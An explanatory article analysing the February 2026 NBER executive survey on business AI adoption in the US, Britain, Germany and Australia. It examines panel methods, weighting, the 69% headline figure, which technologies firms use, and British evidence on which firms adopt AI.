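# How Many Firms Use AI, and How Much: The Adoption and Usage Findings of the February 2026 NBER Executive Survey

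## How the survey was carried out

*Firm Data on AI* is a working paper about how businesses in four countries use artificial intelligence and how their senior executives think it has affected, and will affect, productivity and jobs. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' research, issued it in February 2026 and revised it in March. Its thirteen authors work at the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and universities in Britain, the United States, Mexico and Australia. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report, based on answers from nearly 6,000 executives, that 69% of firms used some form of AI and 75% expected to do so within three years. The executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. About nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on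 employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

Executives answered the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, so the figures describe firms at the turn of the year. The "February" in "the February survey" refers to the month of publication.

### Why the authors wanted a new survey

Existing estimates of the share of firms using AI differed by more than a factor of ten. Among those Yotzov and colleagues list, research using a 2019 US government survey put the share at 3%. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey (the Census survey) gave 5% in February 2024, and the consultancy McKinsey gave 88% of organisations for 2025. British estimates also varied widely. An official survey gave 9% for 2023, a survey that asked whether firms had made specific investments in AI by 2024 gave 25%, and a 2025 survey by the Institute of Directors, a business association,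 gave 49%.

Part of this spread reflects real change, because AI changed a great deal over the six years the estimates cover. By December 2025 the Census survey's estimate had risen to 18%. McKinsey's figure for the same year was still about five times as high, which is far too large a gap for two surveys that seem to measure the same thing. In slides for a June 2026 conference, Yotzov and colleagues attributed the differences to the question asked, the date, which firms were surveyed and who answered within each firm.

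For consistency, four research teams asked senior executives at firms the same questions during the same three months. The authors argue that executives are best placed to see what AI is doing at their own firms and have good reason to be informed about it. They also argue that executives' forecasts are useful because, although nobody, including the companies that build AI, knows how it will affect every part of the economy, an executive may know something useful about one part, and researchers can combine the executives' forecasts.

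### The four panels

Each team added questions on AI to an existing panel, a group of firms that had already agreed to answer questions repeatedly.

The US panel is the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Atlanta Fed has run since 2014. Recruiters work from lists of firms and contacts that the bank buys from commercial data companies. They look first for someone in a senior finance role, such as the chief financial officer (CFO), and otherwise approach the chief executive (CEO) or another senior executive. According to the methods document by Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022), about 49% of the people they reach by telephone or email agree to join, and about 45% of members answer in an average month. Guynn (2024), in *Constructing a representative sample frame using commercial data providers*, reports that more than 40% of one supplier's contacts were bad. The bank changed supplier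 in 2023, and monthly responses rose by 80% within a year. About 1,100 firms answered the AI questions in November 2025.

The British panel is the Decision Maker Panel, which the Bank of England has run since 2016 with King's College London and the University of Nottingham. *The Decision Maker Panel* (Bunn, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A team at Nottingham picks firms at random from a database of company accounts, which held about 73,000 eligible firms before an update in June 2024. The team telephones each firm and asks for the CFO or, failing that, the CEO. Those who join receive a monthly email with a link to a questionnaire that typically takes seven and a half minutes. A little over 20% of the questionnaires come back, or 50–55% among firms that have answered at least once in the past year. The panel spread its AI questions over November, December and January,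 and about 2,000 firms answered.

Germany's central bank runs the German panel, the Bundesbank Online Panel of Firms, which began in June 2020. It is the largest of the four, with 8,000 to 9,000 responses a quarter. The Bundesbank divides the firms into three groups and questions one group each month, so only about 2,500 firms answered the AI questions in January 2026. The bank draws its sample at random from roughly a million firms, each with the same chance of selection (Schmidt, Smietanka and colleagues, 2025, *Bundesbank Online Panel*).

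The Australian panel, the Business Outlook Scenarios Survey, is the newest and smallest, and the only one not backed by a central bank. Macquarie University set it up in 2024 to survey senior financial decision-makers. Executives from 602 firms took part between 1 and 8 December 2025.

| Panel | Run by | AI questions asked | Firms answering | Respondents in senior posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | November 2025 | about 1,100 | about 70% |
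| British | Bank of England | November 2025 to January 2026 | about 2,000 | over 90% |
| German | Bundesbank | January 2026 | about 2,500 | over 90% |
| Australian | Macquarie University | December 2025 | 602 | 87% |

The firm counts differ slightly between documents. The June slides list 2,700 firms for Germany, and their four rounded figures add up to 6,400, compared with "nearly 6,000" in the paper.

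### Making sure that executives are executives

Many online surveys pay people who fit a description to respond. This gives others a reason to pretend they fit it, and a job title is easy to invent. Yotzov and colleagues cite Chandler and Paolacci's 2017 study, *Lie for a Dime*, which found that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents to a paid survey that targets a particular group. That is an upper figure and does not show how many impostors any given survey of AI use contains. In the February text, Yotzov and colleagues nonetheless raised this problem with McKinsey's 88%, which they described as coming from a paid internet survey. The March revision still cites the 88% but omits the criticism.

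To defend their method, the authors point out that a recruiter for the US and British panels speaks to each executive and confirms their position and company before adding them to the online panel. Atlanta Fed staff also verify identities. Neither panel pays its members, so outsiders have no financial reason to pose as executives. The authors suggest that executives take part to share their views, keep up a relationship with the central bank and see the results, and perhaps also out of civic duty. They also argue that a call on behalf of a central bank is more likely to reach a senior person than a call from a market research company.

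Another advantage, which the paper does not stress, is that these executives joined to report on sales, prices and staff, many of them years before anyone asked them about AI. A survey advertised as being about AI may attract firms with something to report on the subject, which a monthly Bank of England questionnaire is less likely to do.

The safeguards are weaker in Australia. The February paper says that the survey teams either do not pay respondents or, "in the case of Australian data", check the data for falsified responses. This wording suggests that some Australian respondents are paid, though the paper does not quite state it. The Australian panel supplies only about a tenth of the answers, so even a serious problem there would change the four-country averages only slightly.

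Respondents also tend to be less senior in the US, where about 70% are CEOs, CFOs or other senior managers, than in Britain, where over 90% are. These figures are averages over several years, not counts from this survey. About 30% of the US answers may therefore come from people outside the senior group whose knowledge the survey relies on. Even a CFO may not know everything that staff do with AI. In the British panel, where the median firm has about 75 employees, Bunn and colleagues reasonably expect a CFO to understand the business as a whole very well. We can be less confident of that in a firm with several thousand employees.

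### How representative the panels are

Each panel aims to reflect its country's businesses, but not all the panels draw from the same population. The British panel recruits only firms with ten or more employees. The US panel includes firms with as few as one, but firms with fewer than ten make up only about 10% of its contact list, according to Guynn's breakdown, far below their share of American businesses. The US panel also leaves out agriculture and government, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* page. German firms qualify if they have at least one employee or taxable turnover above €22,000 (the NBER paper cites an older threshold of €12,500).

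As a result, the firms in the US and British panels are much larger than a typical business. The median firm had 103 employees in the US panel between 2014 and 2022, and 76 in the British panel between 2017 and 2023.

Bunn and colleagues find that larger, older and more productive British firms are slightly more likely to respond. They find no clear link between response and a firm's exposure to Brexit or how hard the pandemic hit its sector. Weighting can correct for differences in size and industry, but it cannot fully remove the bias that arises if better-run firms are both more likely to respond and quicker to adopt AI.

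The paper's claims became slightly more cautious between versions. The February abstract, in the edition published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, opened with a claim to present "the first representative international data on firm-level AI use". The March revision replaced that sentence with a reference to "new evidence". It also removed from the abstract the remark that a quarter of executives reported no AI use, although the 28% figure remains in the body of the paper. The revised text and the June slides still describe the data as representative, but without the word "first".

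Readers may come across either wording because several institutions issued the paper. The Atlanta Fed's edition, listed in catalogues under Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), kept the February abstract. The edition from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago, listed under Barrero and colleagues, has the revised abstract. The main usage figures are the same in the February and March texts and in the NBER's May summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

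### Testing the panels against known facts

Before turning to AI, Yotzov and colleagues test in two ways whether their panels produce reliable data. Both tests use just the US and British panels, because only those have run long enough.

The first compares ten years of the panels' answers with national statistics. It compares the sales growth that executives reported with GDP growth, and growth in their staff with national figures for private or payrolled employment. The series move together through the years before the pandemic, the collapse of 2020 and the recovery, which is good evidence that the panels pick up the turns of the economy. It is weaker evidence that they get the size of the movements right, because the researchers first adjusted each panel series to have the same mean and variance as the official one. That adjustment makes the average level and the typical size of the swings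 match, so the comparison tests only their timing and pattern. For Britain, Bunn and colleagues also show the unadjusted series, and report a strong match with some differences in level.

The second test compares executives' forecasts of their firm's sales and employment growth over the coming year with the growth that followed. The slope of the line relating actual growth to predicted growth is about 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment, based on roughly 36,000 and 41,000 observations, respectively. When one executive predicted sales growth ten percentage points higher than another did, sales at the first executive's firm grew about five points faster on average. A slope of zero would mean that the forecasts did not help predict growth, while a slope of one would mean that a ten-point difference between forecasts corresponded, on average, to a ten-point difference in growth.

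The forecasts are informative, but they overstate the differences between firms by about a factor of two. The authors describe predictions and outcomes as lining up "tightly". This is true of the charts, but they plot averages for groups of firms with similar forecasts, which hides the errors of individual firms.

Two more checks use British data. The sales and employment figures executives give closely match their companies' annual accounts. During the pandemic, executives also reported what share of their employees was on furlough, the government scheme that paid the wages of idle staff, and their answers followed the tax authority's figures very closely. The furlough check is perhaps the closest to a test of the AI questions, because furlough was also a one-off topic outside the panel's regular questions.

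These tests are still only distantly related to AI use, because they all concern sales and staffing. A finance director sees the payroll every month and knew exactly how many people the firm had furloughed. But no ledger records whether a firm "uses AI", and two careful executives could give different answers about the same software. The tests do show that the people on these panels are real, attentive and well informed about their businesses, which rules out some of the worst problems a survey can have.

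The paper also treats the executives' record of forecasting sales and employment as grounds for trusting their forecasts of AI's effects. This is a larger inference, because executives have made sales forecasts many times and seen the results, but have no such experience with AI. The paper itself warns that extrapolating from the recent past is prone to major errors in this field.

### Counting firms or counting employees

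After collecting the answers, researchers have to decide how much weight to give each firm. A firm-weighted average counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted average counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees, so large firms affect the result more.

The choice of weighting can greatly change the adoption rate. Suppose there are ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 each, for a total of 1,000. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 10% by firm and 91% by employment. If only the nine small firms use it, adoption is 90% by firm and 9% by employment. Adoption by firm is the share of businesses that use AI, and adoption by employment is the share of employees who work at those businesses. Neither measures the share of employees who use AI themselves.

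In practice the weighting is less extreme than in this example. The British panel sorts firms into 28 groups, by 14 industries and two sizes (10 to 249 employees, and 250 or more). It divides each group's share of national employment equally among the firms in the group that responded. If a group accounts for 10% of employment and ten of its firms respond, each counts for 1% of the result. A company with 50,000 employees therefore counts no more than one with 300 in the same industry, which keeps a few very large firms from determining the result. The Atlanta Fed weights firms directly by employment in its regular index of expected employment growth, but caps the weight at 500 employees, as Altig and colleagues explain.

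The February survey's results are weighted by employment for the United States, Britain and Germany, but unweighted for Australia. The paper's figure of 69% of firms using AI is therefore, for the most part, closer to the share of employees whose firm uses AI than to the share of firms that use it. Weighting by employment raises the figure where large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, as the survey found in Britain and the United States.

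To calculate the average for all four countries, the authors weight each country's result by its number of responses, not by the size of its economy or workforce. Germany therefore has the most influence, with about two fifths of the responses, while the United States, by far the largest economy of the four, has about a sixth.

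## How many firms use AI, and for what

The survey's adoption figures come from a checklist. Executives in all four countries marked which "of the following artificial intelligence technologies, if any," their business was currently using. The options were text generation with large language models, visual content creation, machine learning for processing data, machine learning for processing images, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". Executives could tick more than one, and a firm counts as using AI if its executive ticked at least one.

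On this measure, Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of firms in the United States used AI, compared with 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The average across the four countries was 69%.

The gaps between the United States, Britain and Germany are probably too wide to be due to chance. The countries are six or seven percentage points apart, and the margin of error for samples of this size is around two points, ignoring the effect of weighting. The order also matches what workers report. Britain's Office for National Statistics cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43% of American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) for their jobs in early 2026. The share was around 36% in Britain and lower in Germany.

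Australia's place at the bottom is less certain, because only the Australian figure gives every firm equal weight. If large Australian firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, as they are in Britain and the United States, weighting by employment would raise the 59%, perhaps enough to close much of the gap with Germany. Britain's figure is slightly higher because its panel leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. In June 2026 the ONS put adoption at 28% among these smaller firms and 35% among firms with ten or more employees.

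### How the 69% is made

The average weights each country by its number of responses. The authors' June 2026 slides give those numbers in round figures, which are enough to reproduce the 69% approximately. The table is an illustration, not the authors' calculation.

| Country | Firms using AI | Firms answering (rounded) | Share of all answers | Points contributed to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
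| United States | 78% | 1,100 | 17% | 13.4 |
| Britain | 71% | 2,000 | 31% | 22.2 |
| Germany | 65% | 2,700 | 42% | 27.4 |
| Australia | 59% | 600 | 9% | 5.5 |

The contributions add up to just over 68.5%, which rounds to the published 69%. With the paper's lower count for Germany, about 2,500 firms, the total rises only to 68.7%.

Counting the four countries equally would give 68%, so the number of responses from each country makes little difference. Weighting them by workforce would raise the average to about 74%, because the United States has the highest adoption and by far the most workers (roughly 160 million, compared with 45 million in Germany, 34 million in Britain and 14 million in Australia). The 69% therefore describes the firms in the four samples and is not an estimate for the four economies combined.

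The American, British and German panels weight their results by employment, so the overall figure is also not a simple share of firms. The average for those three countries alone is just under 70%, which more accurately means that firms employing roughly seven in ten workers use at least one of the listed technologies, according to their executives.

Almost nobody describes the 69% figure in full. The paper's abstract says 69% of firms "actively" use AI, although the survey question covers only current use. The NBER's summary refers to 69% of businesses. The American Action Forum, a policy group in Washington, repeated that wording in *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* and called such widespread use "the biggest surprise" in the results. Some of the surprise comes from the weighting, because small firms make up most of the businesses in any economy but count for less in the 69%.

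### What firms use AI for

On average, 41% of firms used large language models (LLMs) to generate text, making this the most common use of AI. An LLM, such as the model behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language. A firm might use one to draft a bid for a contract, summarise a report or answer a customer's complaint.

About 30% of firms used AI for visual content creation, or making new pictures or video, usually from a written description. For example, an estate agent could add furniture to a photograph of an empty flat, and a small retailer could produce an advertisement without hiring a photographer.

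About another 30% used machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand, to process data. A bank can give the software millions of past payments, some of them known to be fraudulent, and it finds which combinations of amount, time and place tend to signal fraud. It then scores each new payment for fraud risk. An OECD questionnaire on AI in firms lists fraud detection among its examples, along with forecasting, recommendation systems and traffic analysis. Companies were doing all of these things long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

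Image processing (20%) uses machine learning to interpret existing pictures, for example to spot cracked tiles on a production line or read the figures from a scanned invoice. Firms also use AI in robotics (9%), which covers machines that do physical work, and in autonomous vehicles (3%). The authors suggest that these three uses are less common because they suit only certain industries.

Firms could select more than one technology, so these shares overlap. The shares for the six named technologies add up to about 133%, so the average firm using AI selected nearly two of them, not counting "other".

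Because the categories overlap, the share of firms using some form of generative AI could be anywhere from 41% to 69%. While 69% of firms used AI of any kind, 41% used LLMs to generate text. That leaves 28% that used AI but did not tick text generation. Some of those will have ticked visual content creation, which is usually generative too, but the paper does not report how many. The headline figure therefore does not show that 69% of firms use chatbots. At most 28% of all firms, fewer than half of the AI users, count only because of older technology.

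#### A similar list with much lower answers

The ONS's regular Business Insights and Conditions Survey also asks British firms about AI, using a very similar list of technologies. Its June 2026 results cover firms with ten or more employees, as the British panel does.

| Technology | Four-country average | British panel | ONS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 69% | 71% | 35% |
| Text generation with LLMs | 41% | 33% | 18% |
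| Visual content creation | about 30% | 29% | 16% |
| Data processing with machine learning | about 30% | 33% | 12% |
| Image processing with machine learning | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| Robotics | 9% | 14% | 2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% | 3% | – |
| Other | – | 35% | 2% |

The British panel's figure for any AI is twice the ONS figure, even though the ONS collected its answers about six months later, when adoption should have been higher. The list of technologies can explain little of this gap.

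Weighting explains some of the gap between the two figures, because the panel's gives large firms more influence than the ONS's does. But the ONS found that only 49% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, so giving large firms more weight could raise its figure to 49% at most, still 22 points below the panel's.

The gap is even wider in some industries. The ONS found that 13% of construction firms used AI, while the panel found 63%. Accommodation and food had the lowest adoption of the panel's fourteen sectors, at 58%. The ONS found the same rate in information and communication, which was among the industries with the highest adoption in its results.

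The ONS attributes part of the difference to how surveys measure AI use. It says lower estimates tend to measure use by workers or particular parts of a business, while higher ones measure whether the firm uses any AI at all. This is not a fully convincing explanation of the British gap, because the ONS also asks whether the business uses at least one AI technology. The remaining possible explanations are who fills in the form, which kinds of firms reply, and what each respondent takes "use" to mean. A finance director on a Bank of England panel may know of more AI use in the firm than whoever completes the ONS form, or may be more willing to count it. Neither survey shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

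### What the list includes and what it leaves out

The survey's list of AI technologies includes robotics, but factories have used robots for decades, and an arm that repeats the same programmed movement need not contain any AI. The OECD's questionnaire is stricter, giving "self-improving robots" as its example. Because "robotics" appeared under a question about artificial intelligence, some executives in the February survey will have left out simple machines, while others will have counted them. The effect on the total is probably small, since only 9% of firms ticked robotics and many of them are likely to have ticked something else as well.

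Machine learning use is harder to measure, because firms often use it without knowing. It filters their spam, checks their card payments and plans their delivery routes, usually inside software or services they bought for some other reason. Taken literally, the survey question would count almost every business with an email account as an AI user. The OECD's questionnaire asks whether a firm uses AI "actively or passively", but the February survey does not make this distinction. About 30% of firms reported using machine learning to process data, which suggests that most executives did not count AI hidden in ordinary software, though some may have.

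The list has no box for writing software, although programmers were among the first workers to use LLMs heavily, and Yotzov and colleagues cite two studies that found productivity gains from AI in programming. A software company that used AI only as a coding assistant would have had to count code as "text", tick "other", or tick nothing. The list also has no boxes for translation, transcribing meetings, or AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

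A separate survey, the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, did cover agents, and found that 7% of firms using AI had them. It found much lower adoption, at 16% of businesses, but 85% of those adopters used AI for "natural language processing and text generation". The equivalent share is about 59% in the February survey (41% of firms out of 69%) and only 46% in the British panel. The government's category is broader because it includes translation and document analysis as well as writing. An executive whose firm uses a chatbot to search its contracts might hesitate to call this "text generation", but it would fit the government's category.

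Gaps in the list affect the breakdown by use more than the headline figure, because firms can tick "other" for any use that is missing. In the paper's chart of British results, 35% of firms ticked "other", more than ticked any named technology. If that figure is right, the survey did not identify the most common use of AI in Britain at the turn of the year.

This is hard to interpret. Some of it may be assistants built into office software, coding tools, and chatbots that people use mainly to look things up. But the ONS, using a similar list, found only 2% of firms using other AI technologies, and the gap is so large that the chart may be mislabelled. The ranking of uses in Britain is provisional until the authors publish what executives had in mind.

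Examples can help respondents match what they do to the categories in a survey. After a pilot, the UK government's *AI cyber security survey* added specific examples to its list of AI technologies so that businesses would recognise tools they might already be using. Such examples can change the total number of firms that report using AI as well as the breakdown, since respondents will not report a tool they do not recognise as AI.

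### When one employee uses a chatbot

The survey asks what "your business" uses, and executives have to decide for themselves what that includes. Suppose a sales manager at a firm of forty people uses a free chatbot, through a personal account, to polish emails to customers. The firm has not bought anything and has no policy on AI. Its finance director might tick text generation because staff use it for their work, might tick nothing because the firm has adopted nothing, or might not know about the chatbot.

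Some respondents to official surveys clearly do count free tools. The ONS found that in manufacturing, retail, hospitality and administrative services, free software was the most common way for firms to adopt AI. It also found that 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of firms that reported using it. Among its suggested reasons is that employees may use AI tools independently, without the use showing up as the firm's. (Use for education inflates the 55% somewhat as a measure of AI at work.)

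A rough calculation suggests that many executives in the February survey did not count every employee's use either. If 36% of British workers use AI and they were spread randomly among firms, the chance that a firm with ten employees had no users would be 0.64 to the tenth power, or about 1%. For larger firms it would be practically zero. Users are not spread randomly, since an accountancy practice may have many and a scaffolding company none. Even so, it is hard to believe that nobody used AI in the firms that reported no use, which make up 29% of the British panel by weight. Their executives either did not know about their employees' use or did not regard it as the firm's.

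Across the four countries, 72% of executives said they personally used AI in a typical working week, slightly more than the 69% who said their firm used it. So at least a few percent said they used AI themselves but reported no use by their firm. The true share is probably higher, because some executives who don't use AI work at firms that do. However, the question about personal use was not limited to work, so some of those who reported only personal use may have been counting use outside work.

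The order of the questions, however, may raise reported adoption. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, slides for a talk at the San Francisco Fed, that the survey starts by asking executives about their own use. An executive who has just reported using a chatbot for an hour a week may find it awkward to then say that the business uses no AI, and so may count as the firm's use a habit that might otherwise have seemed private. Asking half the panel the questions in reverse order would show how large this effect is.

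The 69% is the share of firms whose executives think the business uses AI, and executives differ in what they count as use. It is almost certainly lower than the share of firms where anybody uses AI, and probably higher than the share that have formally bought or installed it.

However a survey defines AI use, every firm that meets the definition counts fully as a user. A company where one director drafts letters with a chatbot raises the adoption rate as much as an equally weighted insurer that uses machine learning to price every policy. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only the "extensive margin", the economists' term for whether someone does something at all, as opposed to how much. The ONS has recently begun to ask firms how much they use AI. Among British firms with ten or more employees that used AI, 10% described their use as extensive.

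### What firms expect within three years

Executives then answered a follow-up about the same list: "And which do you intend to make use of over the next three years?" On average, 75% ticked at least one technology. The paper presents this as the share of firms that expect to be using AI, up six points from 69% now.

For future use, firms most often chose data processing with machine learning, which replaces text generation as the most common answer. Yotzov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms expect to build their capacity to process data with AI, even if few do so extensively today. It would make sense for this to come second, because anyone can try a chatbot in an afternoon, while a firm that wants to predict its sales has to collect and clean its records and usually pay someone who knows how.

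#### Why expected use falls in the heaviest-using sectors

In three of the fourteen British sectors charted, fewer firms intend to use AI in the next three years than use it now. The share drops from 86% to 80% in finance and insurance, from 83% to 79% in information and communications, and from 87% to 84% in professional and scientific services. It rises in the other eleven, by between two points in transport and storage and 19 in "other production", which includes farming, mining and utilities. The paper mentions that expected adoption increases in "almost all" industries but does not discuss the exceptions.

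These are the three sectors where AI is most common. It would be surprising if banks, software companies and law firms gave it up, especially when every other part of the economy plans to use more.

Small samples are an obvious suspect, since 2,000 firms spread over fourteen sectors leave an average of about 140 in each. But chance alone cannot produce this result if the same firms answered both parts. A firm that uses AI now and plans to continue should tick something in both. If every such firm did so, the expected share could not be lower than the current share in any sample, however small. For the share in finance to fall by six points, firms with at least 6% of the weight must have ticked a technology they use now and then ticked nothing for the future. (If the authors dropped firms that skipped the second part, the two shares would cover slightly different groups, and chance could play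 a role after all.)

The wording of the question is a likely explanation. Executives first list what their firm already uses, and are then asked what it intends "to make use of" over the next three years. Some will have read this as everything the firm will be using by then, and others as only what it will add. An accountancy firm that already uses a chatbot and plans no additions might therefore leave the second part blank, and the results would show it as having no plans to use AI.

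This reading fits the pattern across sectors. Only firms that already use AI can make this mistake, so it should have the largest effect where such firms are most common. Newcomers outnumber the firms that drop out by mistake in construction or hospitality, but not in finance, where only 14% of firms are not yet users. Some executives may also have been unsure about the future or tired of ticking boxes, but neither would explain the pattern as well.

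If this is what happened, 75% is too low as an estimate of how many firms will be using AI. Let *x* be the percentage of all firms that use AI now and will continue to, but ticked nothing for the future, and let *y* be the percentage that do not use it now but intend to. Assuming that nobody plans to stop, the survey's result is

75 = 69 − *x* + *y*

If all these intentions come true, the share of firms using AI will be 69 + *y*, which by the same equation equals 75 + *x*. The firms that misread the question in this way therefore have to be added back to the 75%. If one in ten current users misread it, *x* would be about 7 and the expected share about 82%.

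If the explanation is correct, *x* is not zero, but the British charts do not show its size. The smallest possible correction is to replace the three falling figures with the current ones, which raises the plain average of the fourteen British sectors by about one point, from 79% to 80%. The true correction is likely to be larger, because the eleven rising sectors could contain the same mistake, hidden by the newcomers.

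The 75% also looks low given how fast adoption was rising. It implies a rise of two points a year, when adoption in the British panel had just risen by ten points in less than a year. Growth has to slow as fewer firms remain without AI, but this would be an abrupt change. When the survey was repeated in the summer of 2026, 78% of firms already used AI. Misread questions may be only part of the reason, since executives could also have underestimated how quickly their firms would adopt AI. The word "intend" may also have lowered the figure, because a firm can start using AI without planning to when its software supplier adds it.

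The same problem casts some doubt on the ranking of future uses. If some executives ticked only technologies that would be new to their firm, the uses that were already widespread lost the most ticks, and text generation was the most widespread. Data processing may have ranked first partly for that reason. The broader conclusion that many firms intend to adopt machine learning for their data is more reliable, because executives who ticked only new technologies would still have included it.

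## Which firms use AI: the British evidence

*Firm Data on AI* draws most of its evidence about which kinds of firms use AI from the British panel. Yotzov and colleagues can match firms in this panel to a database of company accounts, which includes details of each firm's directors and figures such as its wage bill and output. The British panel is also the only one of the four that had included questions about AI before. For the United States, the paper charts adoption only against firm size and productivity. As in Britain, larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI.

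### From 61% to 71% in nine months

Between February and April 2025, the British panel survey included its first question about which AI technologies its members used. It repeated the question between November 2025 and January 2026. Over the roughly nine months between rounds, the employment-weighted share of firms using at least one technology rose from 61% to 71%, or about one percentage point a month.

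If the first round was about as large as the second, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than three points. The weighting also keeps the mix of industries and firm sizes steady between rounds. But the paper compares only the overall results of the two rounds and does not report how many individual firms started using AI. Some executives may have counted tools they had overlooked in the spring, perhaps because the first questionnaire made them notice these tools.

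Official figures from the ONS also point to growth in AI use. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that the share of businesses using AI nearly tripled, to about one in three by June 2026.

| Technology | February to April 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 61% | 71% | +10 |
| Data processing with machine learning | 29% | 33% | +4 |
| Text generation with LLMs | 29% | 33% | +4 |
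| Other | 23% | 35% | +12 |
| Visual content creation | 19% | 29% | +10 |
| Image processing with machine learning | 18% | 25% | +7 |
| Robotics | 13% | 14% | +1 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.7% | 3% | about 0 |

Visual content creation grew by half. Text generation rose by only four points, which is surprising given that many of the panel's executives took up AI themselves that year. The largest rise was in "other", which was already suspiciously high. If the chart's labels for "other" and text generation were swapped by mistake, text generation would have risen from 23% to 35%, which is easier to believe. But "other" would still be at 33%, far above the ONS figure. The rise in the total does not depend on these labels.

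Dividing the sum of the technology shares in each column by the share of firms using any AI gives the average number of technologies per user. This average rose by around 10%, from about 2.2 to 2.4, while the share of firms using AI grew by 16%. The gap is wider in the ONS survey. The Next Web reports that the share of businesses using AI almost tripled, while the number of technologies per adopting business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6.

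### Differences between industries

In the second round, adoption ranged from 58% in accommodation and food to 87% in professional and scientific firms, a group that includes lawyers, accountants and engineers. Finance and insurance (86%) and information and communications (83%) were close behind. Transport and storage was next at 73%, and the remaining sectors were between 58% and 73%.

The survey covers so few firms in each sector that each figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so we can't conclude much from the gap between manufacturing (69%) and real estate (72%). The lead of the top three sectors is more reliable. It also makes sense, because most of their employees work at desks with text and numbers, which current AI handles well.

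AI use varies less between industries in the British panel than in official figures. In the ONS survey, information and communication firms were more than four times as likely to use AI as construction firms, compared with 1.3 times in the panel. A broad reading of "use" would narrow the gap in this way, because a construction firm would count as a user even if only one manager used a chatbot.

### Comparing similar firms

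Industry differences also affect other comparisons. For example, law firms pay more than hotels and use more AI, so comparing high-paying and low-paying firms partly measures the difference between law and hospitality. Yotzov and colleagues separate these influences with a regression, which estimates how adoption varies with each characteristic while holding the others constant.

The regression covers 2,793 firms and uses the latest answer from each. Since about 2,000 firms answered in the second round, roughly 800 of these answers must date from early 2025. Each firm scores 100 if it uses any AI and 0 if not, so the results are in percentage points. The average score is 63.6, lower than the published 71%, partly because of the older answers and probably also because the regression weights firms equally instead of by employment.

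For each characteristic, the regression produces a coefficient, which is the expected difference in adoption between two firms that differ by one unit in that characteristic but are the same in all the others. For example, if two accountancy firms have the same staff numbers, pay, productivity and firm age, but the directors average 50 years old at one and 60 at the other, the coefficient on directors' age estimates the difference in their expected adoption. The data need not contain such a pair, because the regression estimates each characteristic's contribution from all the firms together, assuming that the contributions add up. It also compares firms within the same detailed industry and accounts for when they answered, because adoption was rising.

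Employment, wages and productivity enter as logarithms, so going from 50 to 100 employees counts the same as going from 500 to 1,000. Multiplying a coefficient by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, gives the difference associated with a doubling. The employment coefficient is 4.99, so a doubling of employment is associated with a difference of about 3.5 points.

The table converts the paper's coefficients in this way. The last column is a 95% margin of error calculated from the published standard errors.

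| Difference between two firms | Simple comparison (points) | Other characteristics held fixed (points) | Likely range when held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many employees | +2.2 | +3.5 | 2.7 to 4.3 |
| Average wage twice as high | +8.8 | +4.5 | 0.7 to 8.2 |
| Productivity twice as high | +4.4 | +2.2 | −0.3 to 4.7 |
| Directors ten years older on average | −5.3 | −6.0 | −9.1 to −2.9 |
| Firm ten years older | −1.1 | +1.5 | about 0 to 3.1 |
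| Productivity growth in 2025 ten points higher | +2.2 | +2.4 | 0.2 to 4.6 |

Size has the most precisely estimated link with adoption, and the link gets stronger when the other characteristics are held fixed. One likely reason is that many small firms are in professional services, where AI is common, while many large employers are in industries such as hospitality, where it is less common. The coefficient implies that a firm with 500 employees is about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than an otherwise similar firm with 25.

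Large firms also lead in official data. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, calculate from ONS data for 2025 that 27% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 44% of those with 250 or more. The two surveys produce different estimates of how many British firms use AI overall. Part of large firms' lead may come from the yes-or-no measure, since a company with ten departments has ten chances of having at least one that uses AI.

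The wage coefficient, by contrast, falls by half, from 12.7 to 6.4, which suggests that much of the gap in the simple comparison reflected differences between industries such as law and hotels. The remaining 4.5 points per doubling of pay overstates how much pay matters in practice, because few firms pay twice as much as others in the same industry, though they often have twice as many employees as a competitor. A firm paying 20% more would be only about one point more likely to use AI.

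The evidence linking productivity to adoption is weak. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval includes zero, and if there were no link once the other characteristics were held fixed, chance would still produce a coefficient at least this large between 5% and 10% of the time. The database also lacks productivity figures for about a quarter of the firms. These firms stay in the regression with a marker for the missing figure, but they add nothing to the productivity estimate.

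Firms whose directors are ten years older on average are about six percentage points less likely to use AI. Older directors may be less interested in the technology. The gap may also reflect something the regression leaves out, such as family owners who plan to sell soon and see little point in new systems. Or directors' age may affect whether firms report using AI more than whether they use it. A director often fills in the questionnaire, and executives at firms with younger directors use AI more themselves, so they may be quicker to notice AI in the business or to count their own use as the firm's.

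### Are younger firms more likely to use AI?

The revised paper's abstract reports "higher usage rates" of AI "at younger and more productive firms". The February abstract also singled out younger firms. In June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues presented the same British charts under a heading that described AI-using firms as "productive, large, high-paying and young".

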